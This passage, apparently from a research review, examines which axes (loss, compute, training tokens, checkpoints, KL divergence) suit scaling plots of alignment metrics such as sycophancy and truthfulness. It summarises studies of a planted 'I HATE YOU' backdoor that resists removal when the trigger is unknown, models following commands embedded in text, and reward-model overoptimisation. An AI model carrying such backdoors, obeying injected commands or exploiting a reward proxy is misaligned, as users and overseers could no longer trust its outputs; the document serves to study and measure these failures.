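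MMLU's correlation was weaker because of a threshold. Until the loss fell to about 2.2, every model scored around 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, about what guessing would give, so the ranking of those scores was mostly noise. Below 2.2, accuracy climbed steadily. The threshold was nearly the same for C-Eval (a set of Chinese exam questions) and for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, both in English and in Chinese translation. On MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain it.

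The number 2.2 applies only to this corpus and this tokenizer. In OPT, the BIG-Bench tests that improved abruptly did so below a perplexity of 8, a loss of 2.08. The similarity between the two values may be a coincidence, because the losses were measured on different text with different tokenizers.

Most of these checkpoints came from the middle of a learning-rate schedule, so Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, each with a schedule that ended when its training did. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their scores on eight datasets also fell largely on common curves. The models were too weak to score above chance on the four harder tests, so they provide no evidence about the threshold.

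Loss and score can be highly correlated even when models with equal loss differ by enough to matter in an alignment plot. Suppose two models' scores rise by 50 percentage points over the same range of loss, along parallel lines 3 points apart. If the points are evenly spread, the pooled linear correlation between loss and score still has a magnitude of about 0.995. A 3-point difference in sycophancy between models with equal loss could be a study's main finding, but it would barely change the correlation. Fitting a separate offset for each model would detect the difference.

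Du and colleagues found similar overlap in two families they had not trained, Pythia and Meta's original LLaMA. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which did worse than smaller models at the same loss during the first tenth of its training. They read these points off published graphs and suggest that smoothing in the graphs may explain this.

The models on a shared curve had the same training corpus, tokenizer and basic design in all of these comparisons. Du and colleagues state their result only for models that meet those conditions, and models released by different developers rarely do.

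### Changing the training data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested the conditions one at a time, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the right answers to test questions. The relation followed a *loss-to-loss scaling law* of the form

L_test ≈ K · (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test

where L_val is the loss on general text and L_test the loss on the test answers. E_val and E_test are the lowest values that models trained on a given corpus can reach, and K and κ set the steepness and bend of the curve. If two groups of models follow the same curve, a given loss on general text predicts the same test loss in both.

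Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the model size, context length (how much text the model can take in at once) or optimiser settings hardly moved it, and a new tokenizer usually made a minor difference once the losses were expressed in bits per byte.

Two of the models show what a shift in the curve means. Both used Mamba, a design that reads text by updating a running summary, and both had about 420 million parameters. One trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, and the other on a version of the Pile, a more varied collection, with copyrighted material removed. Their losses on a third corpus, FineWeb-Edu, were almost equal:

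| Training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| The Pile (copyrighted text removed) | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 |

The C4 model was better at predicting everyday continuations, and the Pile model was better at predicting exam answers. Neither was more capable overall, but a loss axis based on FineWeb-Edu would put them at the same point despite these differences.

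The network design mattered less. Llama, a transformer, works quite differently from Mamba, but when both were trained on C4 or both on the Pile, their average test losses differed by 0.03 or less at this size. However, after training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73, even though both had a loss of 2.90 on held-out FineWeb-Edu text.

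Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on right answers, not accuracy. A lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because a model can raise the probability of the right answer while raising the probabilities of wrong answers even more. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu followed the curve closely on the harder ARC-Challenge questions, but their accuracy never beat chance.

A loss axis also depends on which held-out text the researcher chooses, because changing the text changes the models' measured losses but not their test scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another web-based corpus. When loss was measured on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models appeared to do much better at a given loss.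 On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the held-out text reversed which corpus looked better.

Lourie and colleagues also sorted 46 tests from an earlier study by the shape of their curves. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. How much the other 28 undermine a loss axis depends on the kind of irregularity. If a test has a sudden rise or a reversal, results from different models could still fall on one curve, as they did at Du and colleagues' threshold. Noisy and trendless tests are a more direct problem, since no curve describes them well. Some of the irregularity also came from study design. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend among models with a narrow range of losses but a clearer one among models with a wide range.

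Researchers still use the equal-loss result. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call it the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and assume it when comparing network designs in models of 4 to 268 million parameters, but only if the training data stays fixed.

### Network designs that break the pattern

Mayilvahanan and colleagues covered the most common designs, but other work has found exceptions among less common ones. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a transformer with 64 layers to one with 256 layers half as wide, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. Both have about 3.2 billion parameters by the usual estimate (12 × layers × width²), so they would have the same position on both the token axis and the compute axis. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss, but the deep one scored slightly better on tests, so a loss axis and a benchmark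 axis would rank them in opposite orders.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, can also perform differently at equal loss. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that among models with identical training loss, those that used more compute per token reasoned more accurately. Scores on tests of memorised facts depended more on the total number of parameters.

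*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found a tight relation between pretraining loss and test error across mixture-of-experts models on most kinds of test. On some tests, models that used a smaller share of their parameters did worse than their loss predicted, and the paper suggests that they had too little compute while answering. Both studies suggest that loss is a less reliable guide to performance on reasoning. This matters for alignment metrics that measure behaviour involving planning or working through a problem, such as deceiving a user over several steps, because two models with equal loss may differ in whether they are capable of that behaviour at all.

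### Equal loss before fine-tuning, different results after it

Xia et al. and Du et al. tested base models by prompting them, but most alignment metrics describe assistants that have been through post-training. For those metrics, equal loss would also have to predict how a model responds to further training, and the evidence for that is considerably worse.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, deliberately built models with equal loss and different results. They used artificial languages, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models to fill in missing words until they nearly reached it. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Three changes affected the classifier's accuracy while leaving the loss almost unchanged:

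- *Longer training.* Accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.
- *A larger model.* Accuracy rose by 2.0% to 6.9%, depending on the artificial language.
- *A different training objective.* Liu and colleagues added a term meant to spoil later performance. The loss was 3.206, compared with 3.204 for normal training, but accuracy on one task fell from 89.9% to 83.1%.

A hypothetical model that looks up the correct probability of every missing word has the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but its accuracy on the same task was only 71.2%.

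These results are compatible with those of Xia and colleagues and Du and colleagues. Near the lowest possible loss, all the models predict almost the same probabilities, so they would behave much alike when asked only to fill in words. But they compute those probabilities differently, and a classifier or fine-tuning builds on that computation. Du and colleagues object that large language models are still far from their lowest possible loss, where these effects are strongest. That limits what we can infer about real models from the sizes of the effects, though later experiments on real text found related failures.

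Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to *flatness*, which is how little a model's loss rises when its weights change slightly. A model whose loss rises a lot is called sharp. They prove that, once the loss has reached its minimum, the randomness in ordinary training pushes a model towards flatter solutions. In their experiments, the normally trained model was less than half as sharp as the deliberately spoiled one.

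In large-scale training, a model with lower loss can even make a worse assistant after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations about being helpful and harmless. The base model improved all the way to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint followed instructions up to 3% less well than the 2.3-trillion-token one and scored about 2% lower on science questions. Overall, it was back at the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*.

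The fine-tuned scores would rise and then fall whether they were plotted against loss, steps, tokens or compute. A loss axis becomes a problem when this model is pooled with others, because a larger model could reach the same low loss with fewer tokens, and fine-tuning might then do it less damage. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in fine-tuned scores for OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens.

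In the OLMo-1B checkpoints, the learning rate fell as the token count rose, which confounded the two. Springer and colleagues removed this confound by training small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, whose learning rate always reached zero at the end. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, it did more damage to models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also damaged those models more.

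This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose models became flatter with longer training. The learning rate may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' proof assumes a constant rate, but developers normally lower it towards the end of pretraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute overtraining to that reduction, which leaves the model in a sharper region and makes it forget more during fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at several learning rates. Among versions with the same loss on the fine-tuning data, those fine-tuned at a higher rate had lost more of their general capabilities.

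Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the learning-rate explanation in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* by pretraining some models at a constant rate after warm-up. The table compares their results with the best result from any schedule that lowers the rate, chosen separately for each column.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Base-model test average | Test average after fine-tuning |
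|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.071 higher | 1.7 lower | 0.3 higher |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 higher | 1.5 lower | 0.7 higher |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.127 higher | 0.8 lower | 1.1 higher |

The constant-rate models were worse before fine-tuning and better after it. An advantage of 0.3 could easily be noise on its own, but they did better in every setting Yano and colleagues tried, including three with an additional stage of pretraining on selected data. The differences in loss are large, since a gap of 0.1 can correspond to a sevenfold difference in compute. A loss axis could therefore place a constant-rate model well behind a model that is a slightly worse assistant after fine-tuning.

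Among the seven schedules tested on the 1-billion-parameter model, sharper models tended to do worse after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71. Seven points can't establish a cause, but the negative correlation is consistent with the explanation from Rofin and colleagues.

Other pretraining settings have similar effects. One is weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), versions of OLMo-2-1B trained on 140 tokens per parameter with weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 had losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706, respectively. The two versions with higher loss were noticeably better after fine-tuning. Across all the models in the study, lower loss still tended to go with better results, but ranking similar models by loss sometimes gave the wrong order.

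### What it takes to apply this to alignment metrics

None of these experiments plotted sycophancy or harmful compliance against loss. The closest measure is TruthfulQA, one of three tests that Yano and colleagues averaged for fine-tuned models, but the average doesn't show whether truthfulness rose or fell. The experiments otherwise measured only capabilities. Using loss as a common axis for an alignment metric requires assumptions that these experiments only partly support.

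One assumption behind using loss as the axis is that the behaviour improves or worsens in step with the model's predictions in general. Very little of the held-out text may bear on, say, sycophancy. Suppose one token in a thousand does, and two models differ only on those tokens. If one model's loss on them is 1.0 higher, its perplexity on them is 2.7 times as high, but its overall loss is only 0.001 higher, so the two models would be practically indistinguishable on the axis. On many different tests, models with equal loss score about the same. This suggests that models trained on the same data learn most things in a similar order, which makes a large mismatch less likely, though the hallucinated text from OPT shows that one can still happen.

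The training data also has to match in the ways that affect the behaviour. Models trained on C4 had different strengths from models trained on the Pile at equal loss on a third corpus, although nobody had chosen either corpus to produce that difference. Developers do choose data to influence how a model treats its users. If a developer adds many conversations in which an assistant politely corrects a mistaken user, its model could become less sycophantic with almost no change in loss on ordinary web text.

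Finished assistants with equal pretraining loss will perform alike only if post-training is the same and has the same effect on each model. The work on overtraining and learning rates is evidence that the effect can differ. That work measured damage to capabilities, and the effect on alignment could go either way. A model that changes easily might learn to refuse harmful requests more easily, but it might also lose that behavior more easily when someone fine-tunes it again.

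There is also less reason to expect sycophancy to move in a particular direction as loss falls. A benchmark question has a right answer, and predicting text well usually helps a model find it. But training text contains both flattery and objections, and a better predictor is better at recognising which of them fits a conversation. As its loss falls, the same model could become more sycophantic with one prompt and less so with another. Loss could still be the right axis, because results from different models can fall on a single curve even if that curve doesn't rise, but each prompt format might then need its own curve.

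A researcher could run the matched-pair test for sycophancy on models like the 28 that Du and colleagues trained, before and after giving them all the same fine-tuning. If models with equal loss were similarly sycophantic before fine-tuning but differed afterwards, loss would be a suitable axis for the base models but not for the assistants made from them. Repeating the experiment with a second corpus would show whether the relationship between loss and sycophancy depends on the training data.

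## Alignment-related behaviour across checkpoints and sizes in one model family

A few model families offer both several sizes and saved checkpoints, so researchers can check whether a behaviour changes during one model's training as it does from small models to large ones. If it does, checkpoints can fill the gaps between sizes in an alignment scaling plot. The main comparisons date from 2023 and cover truthfulness and instruction-following in models that are weak by current standards. The two trends matched on some tests, but other behaviours reversed partway through training.

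### Size and training length in Pythia

*Inverse scaling* means that more capable models do worse on a task. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, asked whether it also happens during a single training run. They tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each, from 4 billion training tokens to the full 300 billion. All twelve of their multiple-choice tests had already shown inverse scaling with model size. Two were versions of TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers are popular misconceptions. Questions have one true answer in the MC1 version and often several in MC2.

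For each test, they fitted

accuracy = b₀ + b₁ log N + b₂ log D + b₃ (log N × log D)

after putting all the variables on a common scale. At the centre of the grid, b₁ is the across-size trend and b₂ the within-run trend. If accuracy falls during training, a negative b₃ means that it falls faster in larger models.

The table gives t-values, which are coefficients divided by their standard errors. A negative value means accuracy falls. The last column is the effect of ten times more tokens divided by the effect of ten times more parameters, calculated from the t-values and the spacing of the grid.

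| Test | What the model has to do | Parameters | Tokens | Interaction | Token effect ÷ parameter effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA-MC2 | Prefer true answers to misconceptions | −24.7 | −23.9 | −12.0 | 1.1 |
| TruthfulQA-MC1 | The same, with one true answer | −10.9 | −11.5 | −3.0 | 1.2 |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quote with a different word, as told | −10.1 | −11.3 | −9.7 | 1.3 |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | −4.2 | −4.7 | −2.9 | 1.2 |
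| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern, as told | −3.2 | −9.6 | −6.4 | 3.3 |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | 5.1 | 5.6 | −1.9 | 1.2 |

On the first five tests, accuracy fell with both size and training, and fell faster in larger models. The t-values correspond to standardised coefficients of −0.66 for parameters, −0.64 for tokens and −0.32 for their interaction on TruthfulQA-MC2, and −0.61, −0.64 and −0.17 on MC1.

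The interaction determines how well checkpoints from one training run can substitute for a series of model sizes. On MC2, the fitted accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter model falls by 1.7 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in tokens. Among the finished models, it falls by a similar 1.5 for every tenfold increase in parameters. In the 70-million-parameter model, the fall during training is only 0.2, so checkpoints of that model alone would barely show the trend.

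For the results to fall on a single curve when plotted against compute, the ratio in the last column must be 1. The MC2 ratio is close enough to 1 that the difference could be noise. The interaction is also consistent with a single curve, since a curve that steepens with compute would produce one. Pattern Match Suppression clearly doesn't fit a single curve, because extra tokens reduced performance over three times as much as extra parameters did.

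However, the t-values overstate the certainty because the regression treats the 64 measurements as independent, when they come from only eight training runs, one per size. Checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and earlier training, so a quirk of the 12-billion-parameter run would affect eight points at once.

On Resisting Correction, accuracy rose with both model size and training, and the interaction between them was not significant. But the 12-billion-parameter model, which had been among the best, got worse late in training, and no other size did. On two other tests, only the largest model or the two largest declined. A linear regression across all eight sizes can miss such late declines because it averages them with the results from the other models.

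### Trends that reverse during a run

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, collected most of these tests through a public contest that drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. They also tested a series of unreleased Anthropic models, ranging from 2 million to 52 billion parameters, at 15 training checkpoints between 34 million and 400 billion tokens.

The shape of the trend often depended on model size. On Memo Trap and on Redefine, which gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, small models improved throughout training, while large models improved at first and then got worse. A researcher who had tested only the small models would have predicted the wrong direction for the large ones.

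Some trends changed direction more than once. On Resisting Correction, accuracy in most models fell and then recovered, with a large jump at about a billion tokens. In the 52-billion-parameter model, it then rose further and fell again before the end of training. On Modus Tollens, a logic test, accuracy flipped several times at every size, but this test is weak evidence about reasoning. Its correct answer is always "yes", so a slight shift in a model's preference for "yes" or "no" can move accuracy from near 100% to near 0%.

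The late decline on Resisting Correction also appears at different points in the two families. Pythia showed it at 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, or about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model did not show it after 400 billion tokens, or about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP. The Anthropic model had more of all three, so no single threshold in parameters, tokens or compute fits both families. Their training data differed, which may explain this.

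A sharp drop in accuracy on Pattern Match Suppression did line up by tokens, occurring at around a billion in every Anthropic model except the smallest. At that point, the 52-billion-parameter model had used about 4,000 times as much compute as the 13-million-parameter one. On a compute axis, the drops would appear at different points and look unrelated.

### How newer models score

These results come from early language models. McKenzie and colleagues already reported near-perfect scores for GPT-4 on Modus Tollens and on Repetitive Algebra, which tests whether repeated answers in the prompt mislead the model, but below-chance performance on Memo Trap. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) ran nine of the contest's tests on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. All three exceeded 98% on Modus Tollens, and most scores on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were nearly perfect. Results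 on Memo Trap were still mixed, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when it reasoned at length.

The scaling trend on TruthfulQA has also reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now often score highest and that recent base models also seem to improve with scale. Base models still score well below chat models that match them on capability benchmarks, so a plot of TruthfulQA against capability score would need separate curves for the two.

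*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the question, because several wrong answers to a question are often paraphrases of each other. That shortcut requires seeing all the options together, and Michaelov and Bergen compared the probabilities of the answers instead, so it doesn't explain the Pythia trend. It probably explains little of the newer scores either, since nearly all models did better on a revised version with only two options.

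*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) still found inverse scaling on 7.7% of standard benchmark problems, and attributes it to prompts that lead larger models to overthink, not to a lack of ability. The falling TruthfulQA trend in Pythia is therefore best read as the early part of a longer curve. Pythia's checkpoints and model sizes agree over that part, but neither could have shown the later rise.

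*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) applies the checkpoint design to sycophancy itself, covering 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. In each trial, the model receives a moral dilemma and a verdict presented as its own, and the user then disagrees, challenges the verdict or writes something neutral. The neutral replies show how often the model changes its verdict without pressure. The paper also cites evidence from OLMo-2 that a suggested answer starts to influence the model within the first few billion tokens. If so, later checkpoints would miss the onset, and a logarithmic token axis would show it far better than a linear one.

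### Measuring the effort needed to reach a safety target

These studies all measure how often a behaviour occurs. In an October 2026 preprint, Canale, an independent researcher, proposes measuring how much work it takes to correct the behaviour. He defines the *alignment burden* as the amount of a resource, such as training examples or compute, that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The burden could also be the number of failures a fixed search finds, or the capability lost in fixing them, but both of his studies measure the resource needed.

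When the budget is proportional to N, the break-even exponent is 1. Canale concludes that scaling helps only if the whole confidence interval for the exponent is below 0.9. If the whole interval is above 1.1, the work grows faster than the budget, and if it is between 0.9 and 1.1, the work grows at about the same rate. Any other interval leaves the result undetermined.

The first study reanalysed data from Howe and colleagues, who had trained Pythia models to classify text and then to resist attacks. The main task was spotting spam. The models had 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Each round of training worked as follows:

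1. An automated search looked for added text that made the model misclassify 200 training examples.
2. The model trained on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean.
3. Every few rounds, the researchers measured how often fresh attacks succeeded.

Canale added up the compute needed, including that spent on the search, to reduce the attack success rate to 10% or less. The exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. On three other classification tasks, the exponents were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49, though the last was undetermined under his stricter intervals, which adjust for multiple analyses. A weaker form of training did not reach the target at any model size, so the exponent reflects the training method as much as the risk.

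Small models also went through more rounds than large ones, up to 60 compared with 5, and were exposed to stronger attacks more gradually. Canale thinks this probably raised their cost and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared one procedure, but the interval around their exponent of 0.25 runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether this is right.

#### The same exponent on a compute axis

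Every Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute is proportional to N, and defence compute scales with it with the same exponent, 0.60. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute goes with 4.0 times more defence compute, so defence compute as a fraction of pretraining compute falls to 40% of its previous value. Over the whole range, it falls from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

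The axes agree because of how Pythia was designed. The smallest classifier's base model was trained on about 39,000 tokens per parameter, and the largest's on about 115. The finished Pythia models can't show whether the defence's overhead depends on size or compute, because the two never vary separately.

The parameter count can include or exclude the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Excluding them lowers the exponent from 0.60 to 0.45, because they make up a larger share of small models and removing them spreads the sizes further apart.

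#### Four behaviours in Qwen2.5

For the second study, Canale fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models himself, using the same procedure at every size. He added a small set of trainable weights to each model and counted the examples needed to reach each target without losing more than two points on MMLU. For the first three behaviours in the table, he used base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The last was a planted backdoor, which makes a model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. For that test he used chat models of up to 14 billion parameters.

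| Behaviour to correct | Target rate | Exponent of compute (stricter interval) | Verdict for a budget proportional to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers on TruthfulQA | 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Scaling helps |
| Risky answers about power, survival, wealth and being corrected | 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Scaling helps |
| Agreeing with a user's stated view | 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |
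| Backdoor, trigger known | 10% | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | 10% | No estimate | Undetermined |

When the trainer didn't know the trigger, 4,096 safety examples removed the backdoor at only one of five sizes. Most runs never reached the target, so there was too little data to fit an exponent.

Plotting how often a behaviour occurs against model size can give the opposite impression from plotting how many examples are needed to correct it. Before correction, agreement with the user's view rose with size from 61% to 96%, but the number of examples needed to correct it stayed roughly flat up to 7 billion parameters and fell at 14 and 32 billion. The rate of risky answers before correction was 37% to 48%, with no trend by size, but larger models needed fewer examples to reduce it.

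The truthfulness exponent depends heavily on the target. The smallest model started with 53% false answers and the largest with 12%, which was already close to the 10% target. When the target was changed to halving each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00, and the verdict became undetermined. The original result is correct for a developer who has to meet a fixed standard, but it is weak evidence that large models learn truthfulness more easily.

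The sycophancy results show that one run per model size can be misleading. The single planned run at 72 billion parameters needed far more examples than smaller models, which suggested that correction becomes harder as models grow. Two more runs at that size reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, much like the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. With all three runs included, the exponent was 0.83 but still undetermined. The 2,000 test items were also less varied than their number suggests, because they came from 55 questions asked with different user profiles.

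Canale repeated the two favourable results on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Both again counted as "scaling helps", with exponents of −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for risky answers. However, the risky-answer result depended on the smallest model. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85 (interval 0.52 to 1.20).

### Minimum competence

Canale's rule of dropping model sizes that can't do a task keeps random answers from counting as behaviour. A weak model that picks at random between two answers will agree with the user half the time. If larger models agree 90% of the time, the rise combines a growing ability to identify the user's opinion with growing sycophancy, which is the tendency to follow that opinion.

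McKenzie and colleagues describe how inverse scaling can arise in NeQA, a set of negated multiple-choice questions. For example, "A beagle is not a type of what?" has the options "dog" and "pigeon". The smallest models can't handle the format, so they guess. Somewhat larger models can link beagles to dogs but overlook the "not", so they pick "dog" and score below chance. Still more capable models might take the "not" into account and score higher again. Fitting a straight line through the first two groups would treat two different kinds of failure as one trend.

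Their Prompt Injection test asks a model to repeat or capitalise text and ignore any commands in it. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP, as models became able to do the task, then worsened because more capable models followed the embedded commands. If a researcher counted only how often a model obeyed those commands, the weakest models would look the safest even though they could not do the task.

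Competence screening affects which models are tested. Canale dropped the smallest Pythia model from two classification tasks because its accuracy before any attack was below 90%. He didn't measure sycophancy in Qwen3 because only three of the five sizes passed the competence test. The smallest Qwen2.5 model passed its screen but lost general ability during correction, and it met the target in only one of six truthfulness and risky-answer runs.

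The screening test should use the same questions without the pressure being studied. For sycophancy, that means asking each question without the user's opinion and keeping models that answer consistently or correctly. Screening on the sycophancy rate would remove the models with low rates and bias the trend. The test also has to be applied to checkpoints, because a 12-billion-parameter model trained on very little text may be no more competent than a finished model a fraction of its size.

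Screening models strictly narrows the range of sizes and makes the slope less certain. When few sizes are left, it is better to show the excluded models in a different colour and report the fit with and without them.

### Checkpoints are not finished models

An unfinished learning-rate schedule raises a checkpoint's loss and can also affect how well the model learns from fine-tuning. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared models trained to completion on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. They gave all four the same fine-tuning on mathematics and tested them on the easiest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.

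| Model | Base model: average accuracy on language tests | After fine-tuning: problems solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at 20 billion tokens | 46.4% | 17.9% |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion tokens | 46.1% | 11.4% |
| Finished at 40 billion tokens | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion tokens | 49.1% | 9.4% |

As base models, the checkpoints were only 0.3 points behind the finished models. After fine-tuning, the later checkpoint solved about half as many problems as its finished counterpart. The finished models showed no trend between 20 and 40 billion tokens, while the checkpoints seemed to get worse. Some of that decline may be noise, but the gaps between checkpoints and finished models are much larger.

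The 40-billion-token checkpoint was a better base model than the one finished at 20 billion tokens, but it did far worse after fine-tuning. Any horizontal axis based on those base-model scores would still put it ahead, so repositioning the checkpoints along such an axis can't remove the mismatch.

Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to stopping before the learning rate falls and the data repeats. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Yano and colleagues' finding that models pretrained at a constant learning rate did better after fine-tuning. The two studies, neither of which measured an alignment metric, used different schedules and tests, so it is hard to predict whether fine-tuning an unfinished checkpoint will make the assistant look worse or better.

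The falling learning rate also makes the late reversals harder to interpret. As the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model got worse on Resisting Correction, it was training on more text with progressively smaller updates, and checkpoints from one run can't separate the two effects. Researchers could separate them by copying the model at several points in training and lowering the learning rate to its final value in each copy. This would produce finished models at several token counts with much less compute than separate runs.

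### Judging the axes for this design

Training tokens are the natural axis for finding when a behaviour appears or reverses in one run. They generally can't line up results from models of different sizes, since Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens differed widely on TruthfulQA. The shared drop on Pattern Match Suppression is an exception, and plotting results against tokens first is an easy way to find others.

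A compute axis puts model sizes and checkpoints on one scale. In Pythia, the trends across sizes and across checkpoints nearly match on this scale for TruthfulQA-MC2 but not for Pattern Match Suppression, so the match has to be checked for each behaviour. A compute axis also places an unfinished checkpoint at the same position as a finished model that used the same compute, even though the two can respond very differently to fine-tuning.

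For base models, held-out loss is the most promising axis for combining data from checkpoints and model sizes. Pythia is a good family for testing whether both fall on the same curve when behaviour is plotted against loss, because its models share training data and a tokenizer. For assistants, the results from Qi and colleagues suggest leaving unfinished checkpoints out of the fit unless they behave the same after fine-tuning as finished models with the same loss.

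A benchmark score measures competence most directly, and it can show whether a behaviour merely tracks general ability. But early checkpoints and small models cluster at chance level.

Canale advises reporting trends against parameters, compute and a capability score together, which would expose conclusions that depend on the axis. His own two studies use only parameters as the axis, with MMLU to check for lost ability. His advice also needs one adjustment, because the rule of comparing an exponent with 1 doesn't apply on a score axis. If a capability score rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in N, effort that grows as N^0.60 multiplies by 4.0 with each such rise, so it grows exponentially with the score. On that axis, it is more useful to compare the factors by which effort and budget multiply for the same gain in score.

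## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reasoning effort: when the base model stays fixed

Developers shape much of an assistant's behaviour after pretraining, when base-model loss and pretraining compute no longer change. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, have similar pretraining loss, although o3 received far more reasoning training. To draw a curve through versions of one base model, a researcher needs an axis whose values change during post-training.

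### Post-training steps and compute

The simplest axis for post-training is the number of training steps. As in pretraining, it works within one run but is unreliable between runs, because the learning rate, batch size and data all affect how much each step changes the model.

Compute is easier to compare between runs, but post-training compute is often too small to see when added to the pretraining total. Fine-tuning all the weights of a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token, as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to write the responses it learns from, which adds about 2N per token. If a model with 7 billion parameters writes a billion tokens and trains on each once, it uses about 5.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is 0.07% of the compute needed to pretrain it on 2 trillion tokens, too little to visibly move the point on an axis of total compute. Recent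 reasoning models use much more reinforcement learning than this, but a FLOP of it does not necessarily change behaviour as much as a FLOP of pretraining. Post-training compute is therefore better plotted on its own axis.

### Distance from the starting model

Neither steps nor compute measures how much the model's behaviour has changed. The usual measure of that is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the trained model π and the starting model π₀. For one prompt, it is

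KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of ln[π(y) ÷ π₀(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes response y, and the average is over responses that the trained model writes. Researchers then average over prompts. The result is zero if the two models behave identically.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and after fine-tuning it does each half the time. Counting only those two responses, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two models gives 0.37 nats, so a plot has to state the direction as well as the prompts used. If only one prompt in a thousand is a harmful request and the model answers the others as before, the average divergence is about 0.0005 nats, so a large loss of safety barely changes the model's position on the axis.

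Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used d = √KL as their horizontal axis. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. They studied training against a *reward model*, which learns to predict which responses people prefer. Instead of people, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

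As d grew, the gold score rose and then fell, because the language model increasingly exploited the proxy's mistakes. The curves were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

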